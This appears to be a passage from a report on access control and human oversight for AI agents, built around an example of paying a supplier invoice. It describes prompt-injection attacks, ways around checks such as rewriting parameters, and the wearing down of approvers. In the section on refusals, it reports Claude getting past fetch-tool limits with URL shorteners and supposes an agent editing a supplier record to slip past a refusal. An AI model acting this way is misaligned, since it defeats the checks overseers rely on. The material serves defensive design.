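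The rules also have to block the right calls. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the checks stopped every attack the benchmark counts, but injected instructions still led to payments to known payees. If Maria's agent could pay anyone in the supplier register, one of the other 899 suppliers could exploit the same gap to divert Hansen's money.

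### Checking what the agent did earlier

A rule that covers a single call can't detect a harmful combination of calls. Maria's assistant may read the supplier list to prepare a report, and it may send email, but it shouldn't email the list to a stranger. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses this with a session record, which infrastructure outside the model maintains and checks on every request.

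The company lists combinations of action types that must not occur in one session, such as reading confidential data and then sending an external message. When one agent passes work to another, the receiving agent can use only the resources, actions and types of data permitted to both. Any combination prohibited to either agent is prohibited to the receiving agent, so bans from earlier in the chain still apply. The person who starts the session declares its purpose in advance. The session also has budgets for such things as irreversible actions, which no agent can raise.

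Muruaga's test inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. This avoids the problem of ageing models because the result doesn't depend on whether an attack can fool a particular model. The system cut the success rate of data theft in AgentDojo from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero, and blocked all 544 data-theft cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent. Checking requests against the session's declared purpose reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

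The checks were fast, taking 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests on an idle machine, but the agents' task completion rate was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 lower in the other. Muruaga's proof that no prohibited combination can occur depends on a complete list of prohibitions and on a system that admits requests one at a time.

Muruaga deliberately leaves detailed checks of arguments to other tools. If a session's purpose is to pay INV-20417, the session check could accept a payment to the wrong account, which Progent's rule above would block. But Progent's rule wouldn't detect that the agent had read the whole supplier list a minute before sending an email. To prevent both problems, a company would need both kinds of check.

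A ban on paying after reading outside text would stop the agent from paying any invoice. A more useful rule would require the account number to come from the supplier register, which means tracking where each value originated. *AGATE* (2026) describes a system that records the sources of an agent's data and tracks them into later requests. In tests, the system refused requests in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. The researchers also found that rewriting a parameter could get around a check.

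These checks also depend on what the record contains. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded agent runs against formal rules. General rules mostly only detected particular types of action. Rules about history did better where the recordings showed how pieces of data were related or when events had occurred. A log that records only "payment created" wouldn't show where Hansen's account number came from.

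### Authority as a list of effects

Wei and Xiong would have companies authorise effects instead of tools. In Wei and Xiong's model an effect combines an action, such as reading, disclosing, changing or spending, with a resource and, where relevant, recipients and an amount. Maria's grant could contain these:

- read invoice INV-20417 and Hansen's supplier record;
- spend 4,200 euros, payable to Hansen's recorded account;
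- disclose the invoice number and amount to the bank;
- change the invoice's status to "paid".

Each tool also needs an "effect contract", a signed list of everything a call might cause, including effects on third parties. If κ(*c*) is the list for call *c*, and *C* is the set of effects in the grant, the enforcement point allows the call only if

κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*.

Suppose the payment tool's developer updates it to also send every invoice to an analytics company. Progent's rules would still allow the call, because the tool's name and arguments stay the same. Under Wei and Xiong's model, the updated contract would include a disclosure that Maria's grant doesn't contain, so the enforcement point would refuse the call. It would also refuse a tool without a contract.

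Wei and Xiong prove five results about this model, each of which needs certain assumptions.

| Result | What it means for Maria's payment | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation can't add authority | No agent that receives part of the work can exceed the original grant | Every enforcement point verifies the credential and applies its full conditions |
| Data can't widen authority | Text in the invoice can't add a payment to another account | Grants and contracts arrive signed and separately from documents, and every effect passes a check |
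| Nothing outside the grant happens | The payment tool can't also disclose the invoice to an analytics company | Contracts list every possible effect, and every effect passes a check |
| Agents can't exceed a shared budget | Two agents can't pay 4,200 euros each | A shared record reserves amounts in one indivisible step, stays available and recognises retries |
| No restriction disappears between systems | The last system in the chain still applies the limit to Hansen's account | Each protocol passes on restrictions and data labels with their meaning intact |

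The proofs are short, and most of the practical difficulty is in the right-hand column. Contracts for outside services are the hardest part, because the company can't inspect the services' code. If the developer left the analytics company out of the contract, the third guarantee would fail without warning. Wei and Xiong acknowledge this. They did not measure a deployment, so it's unknown how often contracts would be wrong or what the whole system would cost to run.

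The guarantee about data is also limited. If Maria's grant allowed a payment to either of two Hansen accounts, text in the invoice could still influence which one the agent chose, or cause the agent to give up and pay nobody.

#### Restrictions that disappear on the way

The last result in the table addresses the loss of detail described earlier, in which "send this summary to Alice" becomes "may send mail" and then "token valid". If a document causes the agent to send the summary to Bob instead, only a component that checks the original grant can stop the message.

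Wei and Xiong prove that each dropped restriction can only expand what the next system permits. To prevent this, they propose that messages between systems carry at least four fields: a label for the data's sensitivity and origin, a short code computed from the grant's conditions, the grant's version, and a sequence number. A mail system that received the code could detect a missing condition. Neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to each other, currently has such fields.

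#### Information without authority

Wei and Xiong sort everything an agent reads into data, evidence and authority, according to its source. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains why limiting the form of an answer isn't enough. Suppose a workflow asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release, and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer contains almost no information, but it determines whether confidential data leaves the company. The source therefore needs authority to approve releases.

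Maria's condition that the goods must have arrived works the same way. The agent can rely on the warehouse system to confirm delivery, but not on an email from Hansen, however plausible, because the company has made the warehouse responsible for recording deliveries.

Under the survey's proposal, an agent could use evidence to make a choice that the grant leaves open, but anything that expands the grant would have to come from an authorised source. A company can authorise some changes beforehand, for example by letting the agent follow instructions from a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions.

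### Two agents and one payment

A request can satisfy every rule described so far and still be wrong because of what another agent has just done. Suppose the coordinating agent gets no reply from its payment agent and gives the job to a second one. Each has permission to make one payment of 4,200 euros. If both pay, Hansen receives 8,400 euros instead of 4,200, even though neither agent exceeded its limit.

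The company can prevent this with a shared ledger that records how much of the task's budget agents have reserved or spent:

1. The ledger starts with 4,200 euros available for the task.
2. The first payment agent asks to pay. The ledger checks the balance and reserves the full amount in one indivisible step, which leaves nothing available.
3. The second agent asks to pay. The ledger finds no money available, and the enforcement point refuses.
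4. If the bank confirms the first payment, the reservation becomes spending. If the bank confirms that the payment failed, the ledger releases the money.

At every moment, with a budget of *B*,

reserved + spent ≤ *B*.

Step 2 has to be indivisible because otherwise both agents could check the balance before either had reserved anything. AuthZEN leaves records of reservations to the company. It lets an enforcement point send several requests in one message but treats them as independent, so a decision point without a ledger could approve both payments in a single reply.

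Timeouts make this harder because if the bank connection doesn't answer, the first agent can't know whether the payment went through. A conventional program would resend the request with the same identifier, and a bank system that supports duplicate detection would ignore the repeat. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. It might change the arguments, use a different tool or split the payment into two of 2,100 euros, and the new requests wouldn't have the old identifier. The ledger still helps because Wei and Xiong would treat an unconfirmed payment as spent until the bank reports otherwise, leaving no money available for the two smaller payments.

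A budget for each task doesn't limit the total across tasks. An attacker who got Maria's assistant to open ten tasks with budgets of 4,200 euros each could take 42,000 euros without exceeding any of them. Wei and Xiong therefore propose a further limit on each person's total across all their tasks. This limit has to be high enough for a busy day at month-end, when it will protect the company least.

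### Approvals that go out of date

An agent's authority can change between requesting an action and the action taking effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes giving that authority a version number, or "epoch", which goes up whenever the authority changes. In the paper's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, with no change to the policy itself, and the epoch becomes 42. When the order is about to take effect, the enforcement point rejects it, and the agent has to request authorisation again.

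The fraud team's review could advance the epoch for payments to Hansen in the same way. The check would have to run when the queued payment leaves for the bank, because a check at nine o'clock would miss a review that starts at noon. Shajari tested the method only in simulated trading.

A company also has to choose which changes should stop a payment. If every change did, a colleague who added a comment to the invoice would block it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this problem on 16 kinds of computer administration, such as restarting a job or granting a role. They altered the data between an agent's reading of it and its action, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in a way that made the action unsafe. In a PostgreSQL database, they compared three checks:

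- A check for any change in the system blocked every action after a harmless change.
- A check on the version of the particular record blocked 80% of them.
- A check of the conditions that made the action safe blocked none.

All three stopped every unsafe write in the main test. Software that checked the conditions and then wrote the data in a separate step made unsafe writes in 45.5% of cases, because the experimenters timed their changes to fall between the two steps. For Maria, the payment system would have to confirm that the invoice is still unpaid and mark it for payment in the same operation.

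Checking the actual conditions works only if someone has listed them. Zheng and colleagues tested five further hazards that the conditions didn't cover, and all five got through. If Maria's company checks that the invoice is unpaid and that the amount and account match, but has no condition about fraud reviews, Hansen's payment will still go out at three o'clock. Some conditions also depend on another system, such as an outside sanctions list, so the payment system can't combine the check and the payment in one database operation.

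Zheng and colleagues also found that the software should remember the record's version instead of relying on the model to repeat it. When they used the version number the model supplied, unsafe writes occurred in 4.9% of decisions. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small open model, gave a different version from the one it had just seen. Larger models would probably copy the number more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on them for this.

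### After a refusal

When a system refuses a request, a conventional program usually stops or reports an error, but an agent may look for another way to finish the task, which is often what the user wants. For example, an agent that is refused a whole folder of invoices might then ask for the one it needs. Progent's default refusal message includes the words "Please try other tools or arguments" and reminds the agent of the user's task.

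The same persistence can lead an agent to work around the refusal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction, for example by using URL-shortening services to get past limits in its fetch tool. If a payment is refused because of the bank account, Maria's agent might ask to change the account in Hansen's supplier record to the refused one. A rule that compares the payment with the record would then approve it. The task grant therefore has to exclude changes to the record, and the decision point has to treat that exclusion as part of protecting the payment.

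The amount of detail an agent receives about a refusal also matters. Muruaga assumes that an attacker can find the limits of an agent's authority by watching which requests succeed. AuthZEN's examples include separate reasons for a refusal for administrators and users, so a company could log that the account number failed to match while telling the agent only that it may not make this payment. But if the explanation is too limited, an agent with a legitimate task has to guess what to change.

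Progent can also end the run or notify the user, and the company can choose the response for each rule. For a missing purchase order, the agent could reasonably receive an explanation and ask for access. A payment to an unrecorded account is a stronger sign that something has gone wrong, so stopping the run would be safer than letting the agent try again.

### Tool servers without a lock

These checks protect only the routes on which a company has installed them. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined servers that offer tools to agents over the public internet. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each one MCP's opening message, and found 7,973 live servers.

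| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure overstates how common serious exposures are. But one was a company's internal customer database, left without authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The study doesn't cover servers reachable only inside a company's network, where Maria's payment tool would normally be.

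Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Some flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The 119 aren't a random sample of the 2,428, because the researchers concentrated on servers where programs can register automatically and had to leave out many they couldn't reach or use.

*Exposed by Design* (2026), an August audit, found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. That share isn't comparable with the 40.55%, because it includes servers protected by fixed tokens or API keys. Across a larger group of 640 servers, the audit also found 687 tools that run operating-system commands without requiring authentication. Anyone who can connect to one of those tools can run commands on the machine behind it.

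## Human approval, audit records and separation of duties

When the payment system refuses the agent access to the purchase order, or blocks a payment to an account that isn't in Hansen's record, someone has to decide what happens next. Glover, in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, expects that at insurers that use agents to settle claims, people will mainly handle exceptions, review unusual cases and write the policies, while agents carry out the steps. Someone also has to be accountable for a payment that goes wrong, and many companies want a second person to check large payments before they are sent.

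### Consent fatigue

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes a task grant from an approval, in which a person explicitly permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. For example, if a user's grant leaves out a purchase order, the user can approve access to it when the agent asks.

Asking a person to approve every action is the simplest policy, but Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST warn that it leads to consent fatigue. They compare it to an attack on phone sign-ins, in which someone who has stolen a password sends prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. Even without an attacker, an agent that asks too often teaches people to click "allow" by reflex, and their approval then no longer provides the accountability it was meant to.

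Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

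The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than Maria would be with her employer's money, but that doesn't easily explain why they got worse as the session went on. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an "auto mode" in which a model reviews each action instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software each supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, including reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

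| How participants gave permission | Participants | Average number of prompts | Out-of-task actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They set rules in advance: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Writing rules in advance gave the weakest protection, mostly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions the agent asked about. Yan recruited some participants only for the third group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised. Some approvals may also have been sensible. When participants decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. A company has less freedom than a traveller to approve such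 extra actions, since Maria can't authorise an agent to read payroll data just because it seems useful.

#### What the prompt says

People also approve things they can't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on their files. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Maria would have the same trouble with "Run payment batch 0412?" A prompt that said "Pay Hansen 4,200 euros; this account is not in the supplier record" would give her a reason to stop.

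Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools show whether an action is reversible and avoid treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since these may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. In Maria's case, rejecting the approach would also rule out the workaround of changing Hansen's record to match a refused account.

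The other remedy is to ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how large platforms sort actions into tiers. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a human reviewer. Maria's agent could read the invoice without asking and request approval only for the payment.

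Attackers may exploit this remaining approval prompt. The same report cites Google DeepMind research on possible attacks that wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary. The company's software should write the prompt from the actual payment request, because the agent that read the invoice might describe the payment misleadingly.

### Approving one exact operation

Even careful approval gives little protection if the agent's credential also allows other payments. Maria may read the prompt, check the account and click "approve", but an agent with a token for creating payments could still send a different one.

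Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol that ties the approval to a single operation and keeps the credential away from the agent. A separate program, the custodian, stores the credential in encrypted form. Maria's payment would go like this:

1. The agent proposes an operation, such as paying 4,200 euros to Hansen's recorded account for invoice INV-20417.
2. The custodian adds a random number that works only once and sends both to Maria's phone.
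3. The phone displays the operation. Maria approves it with her fingerprint, and the phone signs a code computed from the operation and the random number. The same fingerprint check produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the credential.
4. The custodian checks the signature, decrypts the credential and makes that payment. The agent receives only the result.

Let *o* be the description of the operation, *r* the random number and *d* a fixed label for this use. H is a hash function, which turns data into a short code that changes if the data change, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The phone signs

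β = H(*d* ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)).

If a hijacked agent changes the account number after Maria approves, the custodian computes a different β and the signature doesn't match. If the agent resubmits the old approval, the custodian finds that *r* has already been used.

The description *o* has seven fields, which Maria's phone would have to display in words she understands.

| Field | Maria's payment |
|---|---|
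| Type of action | Use a stored credential |
| Target | Her credential for the payment system |
| Scope | INV-20417, 4,200 euros, Hansen's recorded account |
| Who may redeem the approval | The custodian |
| Who may receive the credential itself | Nobody |
| Expiry | Ten minutes |
| Number of uses | One |

The European Union's payment rules, known as PSD2, already require the code that approves an online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. Yu and colleagues call such methods the closest precedent for their own, SUDP. But bank customers normally enter the payment in the bank's own app, whereas SUDP is designed for payments that an untrusted agent proposes.

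Yu and colleagues prove that a hijacked agent can only propose operations and can't obtain a credential it could reuse. The proof depends on the description of each operation covering everything relevant. If the payment system accepted an optional instruction to skip sanctions screening, and the description had no field for it, the agent could add that instruction without Maria seeing it. The company also has to protect the custodian, because an attacker who controls it during a payment can read the decrypted credential.

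In tests, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to a request, but software simulated the phone and no person took part. The main burden is the time users spend approving requests, which Yu and colleagues have not yet measured. For low-risk work such as reading an inbox, the protocol lets users approve unlimited uses until an expiry date. This reduces the number of prompts and still keeps the credential from the agent, but it gives the agent a standing permission again.

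The protocol can't correct a bad decision. If Maria approves a payment to the fraudulent account on the invoice's last page, the custodian will send the money. The payment system should therefore compare the account with the supplier record before anyone asks her, so that she can't approve that payment out of habit.

### Approving a plan in advance

Fisher and Galluzzo mention another way to reduce fatigue, "flight plans", which a person approves before the agent starts. Maria would see one plan, in which the agent reads the invoice, Hansen's record and the purchase order, pays at most 4,200 euros to the recorded account, and marks the invoice as paid.

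People seem to review plans more closely than individual permission prompts. Anthropic says that Claude Code's users approve 97% of those prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A programmer may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, so these figures don't prove that users catch more dangers when they review plans. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

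An approved plan limits the agent only if some component enforces it. Yu and colleagues allow one signature to cover an ordered list of operations, so the custodian could check each step against what Maria signed. But the list has to contain the amount and account from the start, so this works for an invoice already in the accounting system but not for one the agent still has to find.

Plans also need a rule for when the agent may depart from them. A limit of "at most 4,200 euros" lets the agent take a discount without asking again, but a change of account should require a new approval. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during the task to confirming once at the end. It would be sensible for Maria to approve the plan, then approve again just before the payment if anything important has changed.

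### What the payment record should contain

Suppose Hansen calls in February to say the money never arrived. The company's investigator starts with the payment system's log, but how useful the log is depends on which identity the agent used.

| How the agent acted | What the log contains | What the investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| With Maria's password | Maria paid 4,200 euros | Whether Maria or an agent made the payment |
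| As a service principal | The invoice agent paid 4,200 euros | Who asked for it |
| Through a user account made for the agent | A user named "invoice-agent" paid 4,200 euros | Who asked for it, and possibly whether this user is a person |
| With a token that names both | Maria, through the invoice agent, paid 4,200 euros | What she asked for and why the system allowed it |

In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell AI agents' activity from people's.

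An investigator can identify both the person who requested a payment and the agent that made it if the token names both and the payment system copies those names into its log. To explain the payment, the investigator needs three more log entries.

| Field | Entry for Maria's payment |
|---|---|
| Requester | Maria, 4 December, 14:52 |
| Agent | Invoice agent, acting for Maria |
| Task grant | One payment of 4,200 euros for INV-20417, to the account ending 8603 |
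| Rule applied | Allowed: the invoice is unpaid, and the amount and account match the grant |
| Effect | The bank confirmed 4,200 euros to the account ending 8603 at 15:04 |

With all five, the investigator can work out where the process failed. If the bank paid an account other than the one in the grant, the enforcement point failed. If the two accounts match but the account isn't Hansen's, someone probably changed the supplier record before the company's software wrote the grant. If there is no grant at all, the agent reached the payment system by a route that nobody was checking.

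The enforcement point should write these entries, because a model's explanation of its own actions is poor evidence, as the PocketOS case showed. It should also log refusals, since three refused payments to an unknown account would be an early sign that someone had tampered with an invoice. The login service, the payment system and the bank connection each keep their own log, so all three need to record the same task number. Otherwise, the investigator will have to match entries by time and amount.

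An approval through SUDP adds Maria's signature on the exact operation. Yu and colleagues consider this stronger direct evidence than a login service's statement about who was using the system. The signature proves that someone used her phone and fingerprint to approve the payment to that account, but not that she read the account number.

#### A medical record in an insurance claim

Audit records matter at least as much when the agent only reads. Glover describes an injury claim in which a medical provider's agent sends an insurer's agent only the treatment and billing details relevant to the claim. Glover wants the insurer to be able to trace each automated decision to a particular agent, the authority behind it and the evidence it used. The case is hypothetical, and Glover doesn't expect insurers to automate whole claims until about 2032.

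If the patient has broken her wrist, the clinic's agent needs the X-ray report and the bill, but her file may also contain psychiatric notes. If the log entry is only "agent opened patient file", the clinic can't tell her whether the agent read those notes or sent them to the insurer. For this task, the effect field would have to list each document the agent opened, each one it disclosed, and the recipient. Because document titles can reveal a diagnosis, the clinic would also need to restrict who can read the log.

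### Separation of duties

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that nobody can complete it alone. If one clerk prepares a payment and another approves it, a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake gets through only if both clerks miss it. A company can enforce this by never giving one person both permissions, or by having the payment system check that different people prepared and approved each payment.

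A shared service principal defeats the rule that no single identity may have permission both to prepare and to approve payments, because it needs every permission its users need. A hidden instruction in one invoice could make it prepare a payment and approve it a second later. The log would show two separate steps even though the same program made both decisions.

The second method can fail when agents use people's identities, depending on which names the payment system compares. Here, the second approver is Jonas, the clerk from another subsidiary.

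| Who prepares the payment | Who approves it | Different users? | Different agents? | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, through the invoice agent | Maria, through her personal assistant agent | No | Yes | No |
| Maria, through the invoice agent | Jonas, through the same invoice agent | Yes | No | Only if Jonas makes the decision himself |
| The invoice agent, as a service principal | The same service principal | No user recorded | No | No |
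| Maria, through the invoice agent | Jonas, on his own screen | Yes | No agent approves | Yes, if he checks |

In the first row, an older payment system that checks only the user would refuse the payment because Maria's name appears twice. A newer one that treats each agent as a principal might compare the agents instead and accept the payment because they differ. Giving agents their own identifiers improves the log but can weaken this control if the company doesn't change the comparison. In the second row, comparing users isn't enough, because a hijacked agent with tokens for both Maria and Jonas could use one after the other.

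The payment system should therefore compare both. If *u*₁ and *a*₁ are the user and agent that prepare the payment, and *u*₂ and *a*₂ those that approve it, it should require

*u*₁ ≠ *u*₂ and *a*₁ ≠ *a*₂,

and refuse any step that has no accountable user behind it. (If Jonas approves on his own screen, *a*₂ is empty and the second condition holds.) For the nightly run, which has no user, a person could approve the whole list of payments before it goes to the bank.

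Two agents with separate identities can still share a single point of failure. If both run on the same model and read the same invoice, an instruction hidden in the invoice may manipulate both. The approving agent would be more independent if it never read the invoice and took the account number from the supplier register. It should also have a different owner from the other agent, because whoever controls a blueprint in Microsoft's system controls all the agents made from it.

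#### Whether the second person looks

A human approver avoids these problems but can start approving out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents before it goes into use. As reviewers gained experience with agents, they approved more of the agents' changes and wrote fewer comments. Their approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the pattern. Improvements in the agents may explain some of the increase in approvals, and the paper treats the combined pattern as suggestive evidence of habituation rather than proof.

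Jonas faces the same temptation if he has already seen 500 correct payments from the invoice agent. In Anthropic's experiment, the model did far better than the human reviewers, so the company might want a model to screen payments and send him only the doubtful ones. But the model still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. For payments, ordinary code can compare the amount and account more reliably than Jonas or a model, which leaves him to check things such as whether the company ordered the goods.

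### Who answers for the payment in a bank

Banks have more reason than most companies to name a responsible person. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, says that Britain's senior managers regime and Australia's financial supervisor, APRA, expect a named individual to be accountable for what AI does. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, quotes him as saying that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, with the head of security responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. This is a vendor's reading of the rules, not guidance from either regulator.

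Under that division, the finance director would answer for a misdirected payment to Hansen, and the head of security would answer for the missing check on the account number. Maria would still have to explain her approval, but it would be unfair to make her the main safeguard when she gets fifty prompts a day.

According to Retail Banker International's summary of Celent's report, a bank's head of security can find out within an hour how many employees have access to the core banking system, but often can't say how many agents do or under whose authority they act. Celent also expects pressure from the EU's AI Act, including its high-risk provisions for credit scoring and mortgage affordability tools. Those provisions probably wouldn't apply to an agent that only pays suppliers, so a bank would need its own rules for tasks like Maria's.

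### What companies say they do

Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets and published the results in October 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Of those surveyed, 70% said their organisation now lets AI make decisions and take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

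If both answers are accurate, between 21% and 51% of the organisations have handed over such decisions without being able to audit all of them. The question doesn't specify which decisions, though, so a company that lets an agent sort support tickets would count towards the 70%, as would one that lets an agent pay suppliers.

Respondents were more confident when the question was vaguer. Zorz reports that 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data. Most agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, making it the least-chosen control.

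Other surveys report quite different results. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports that in research by Salt Security, another vendor, only 12.5% of respondents fully tracked their agents' actions, about a quarter of Illumio's figure for a similar question. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 46% can't easily produce a complete 30-day audit trail for one agent. It also says that 32% can automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% need hours and manual work.

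Some companies may be growing more cautious about letting agents change live systems without human review. In VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed certain changes of this kind, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered. It is also consistent with Illumio's result, since a company can delegate more than it did last year and still become more cautious about its live systems.

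Most sponsors of these surveys sell products for the problem they ask about. They choose the questions, and worrying answers help their sales. Respondents describe their own companies, usually without testing what they say. Such surveys are poor evidence of how many agents are out of control, but they are more useful when the same people answer a general question and a specific one. In a survey by Cequence, which sells protection for agents, and the research firm EMA, 94% of respondents trusted that their agents didn't have excessive permissions, while 33% enforced this. The sponsor's interest may have shaped both questions, but it doesn't easily explain why so many respondents trusted limits they weren't enforcing.
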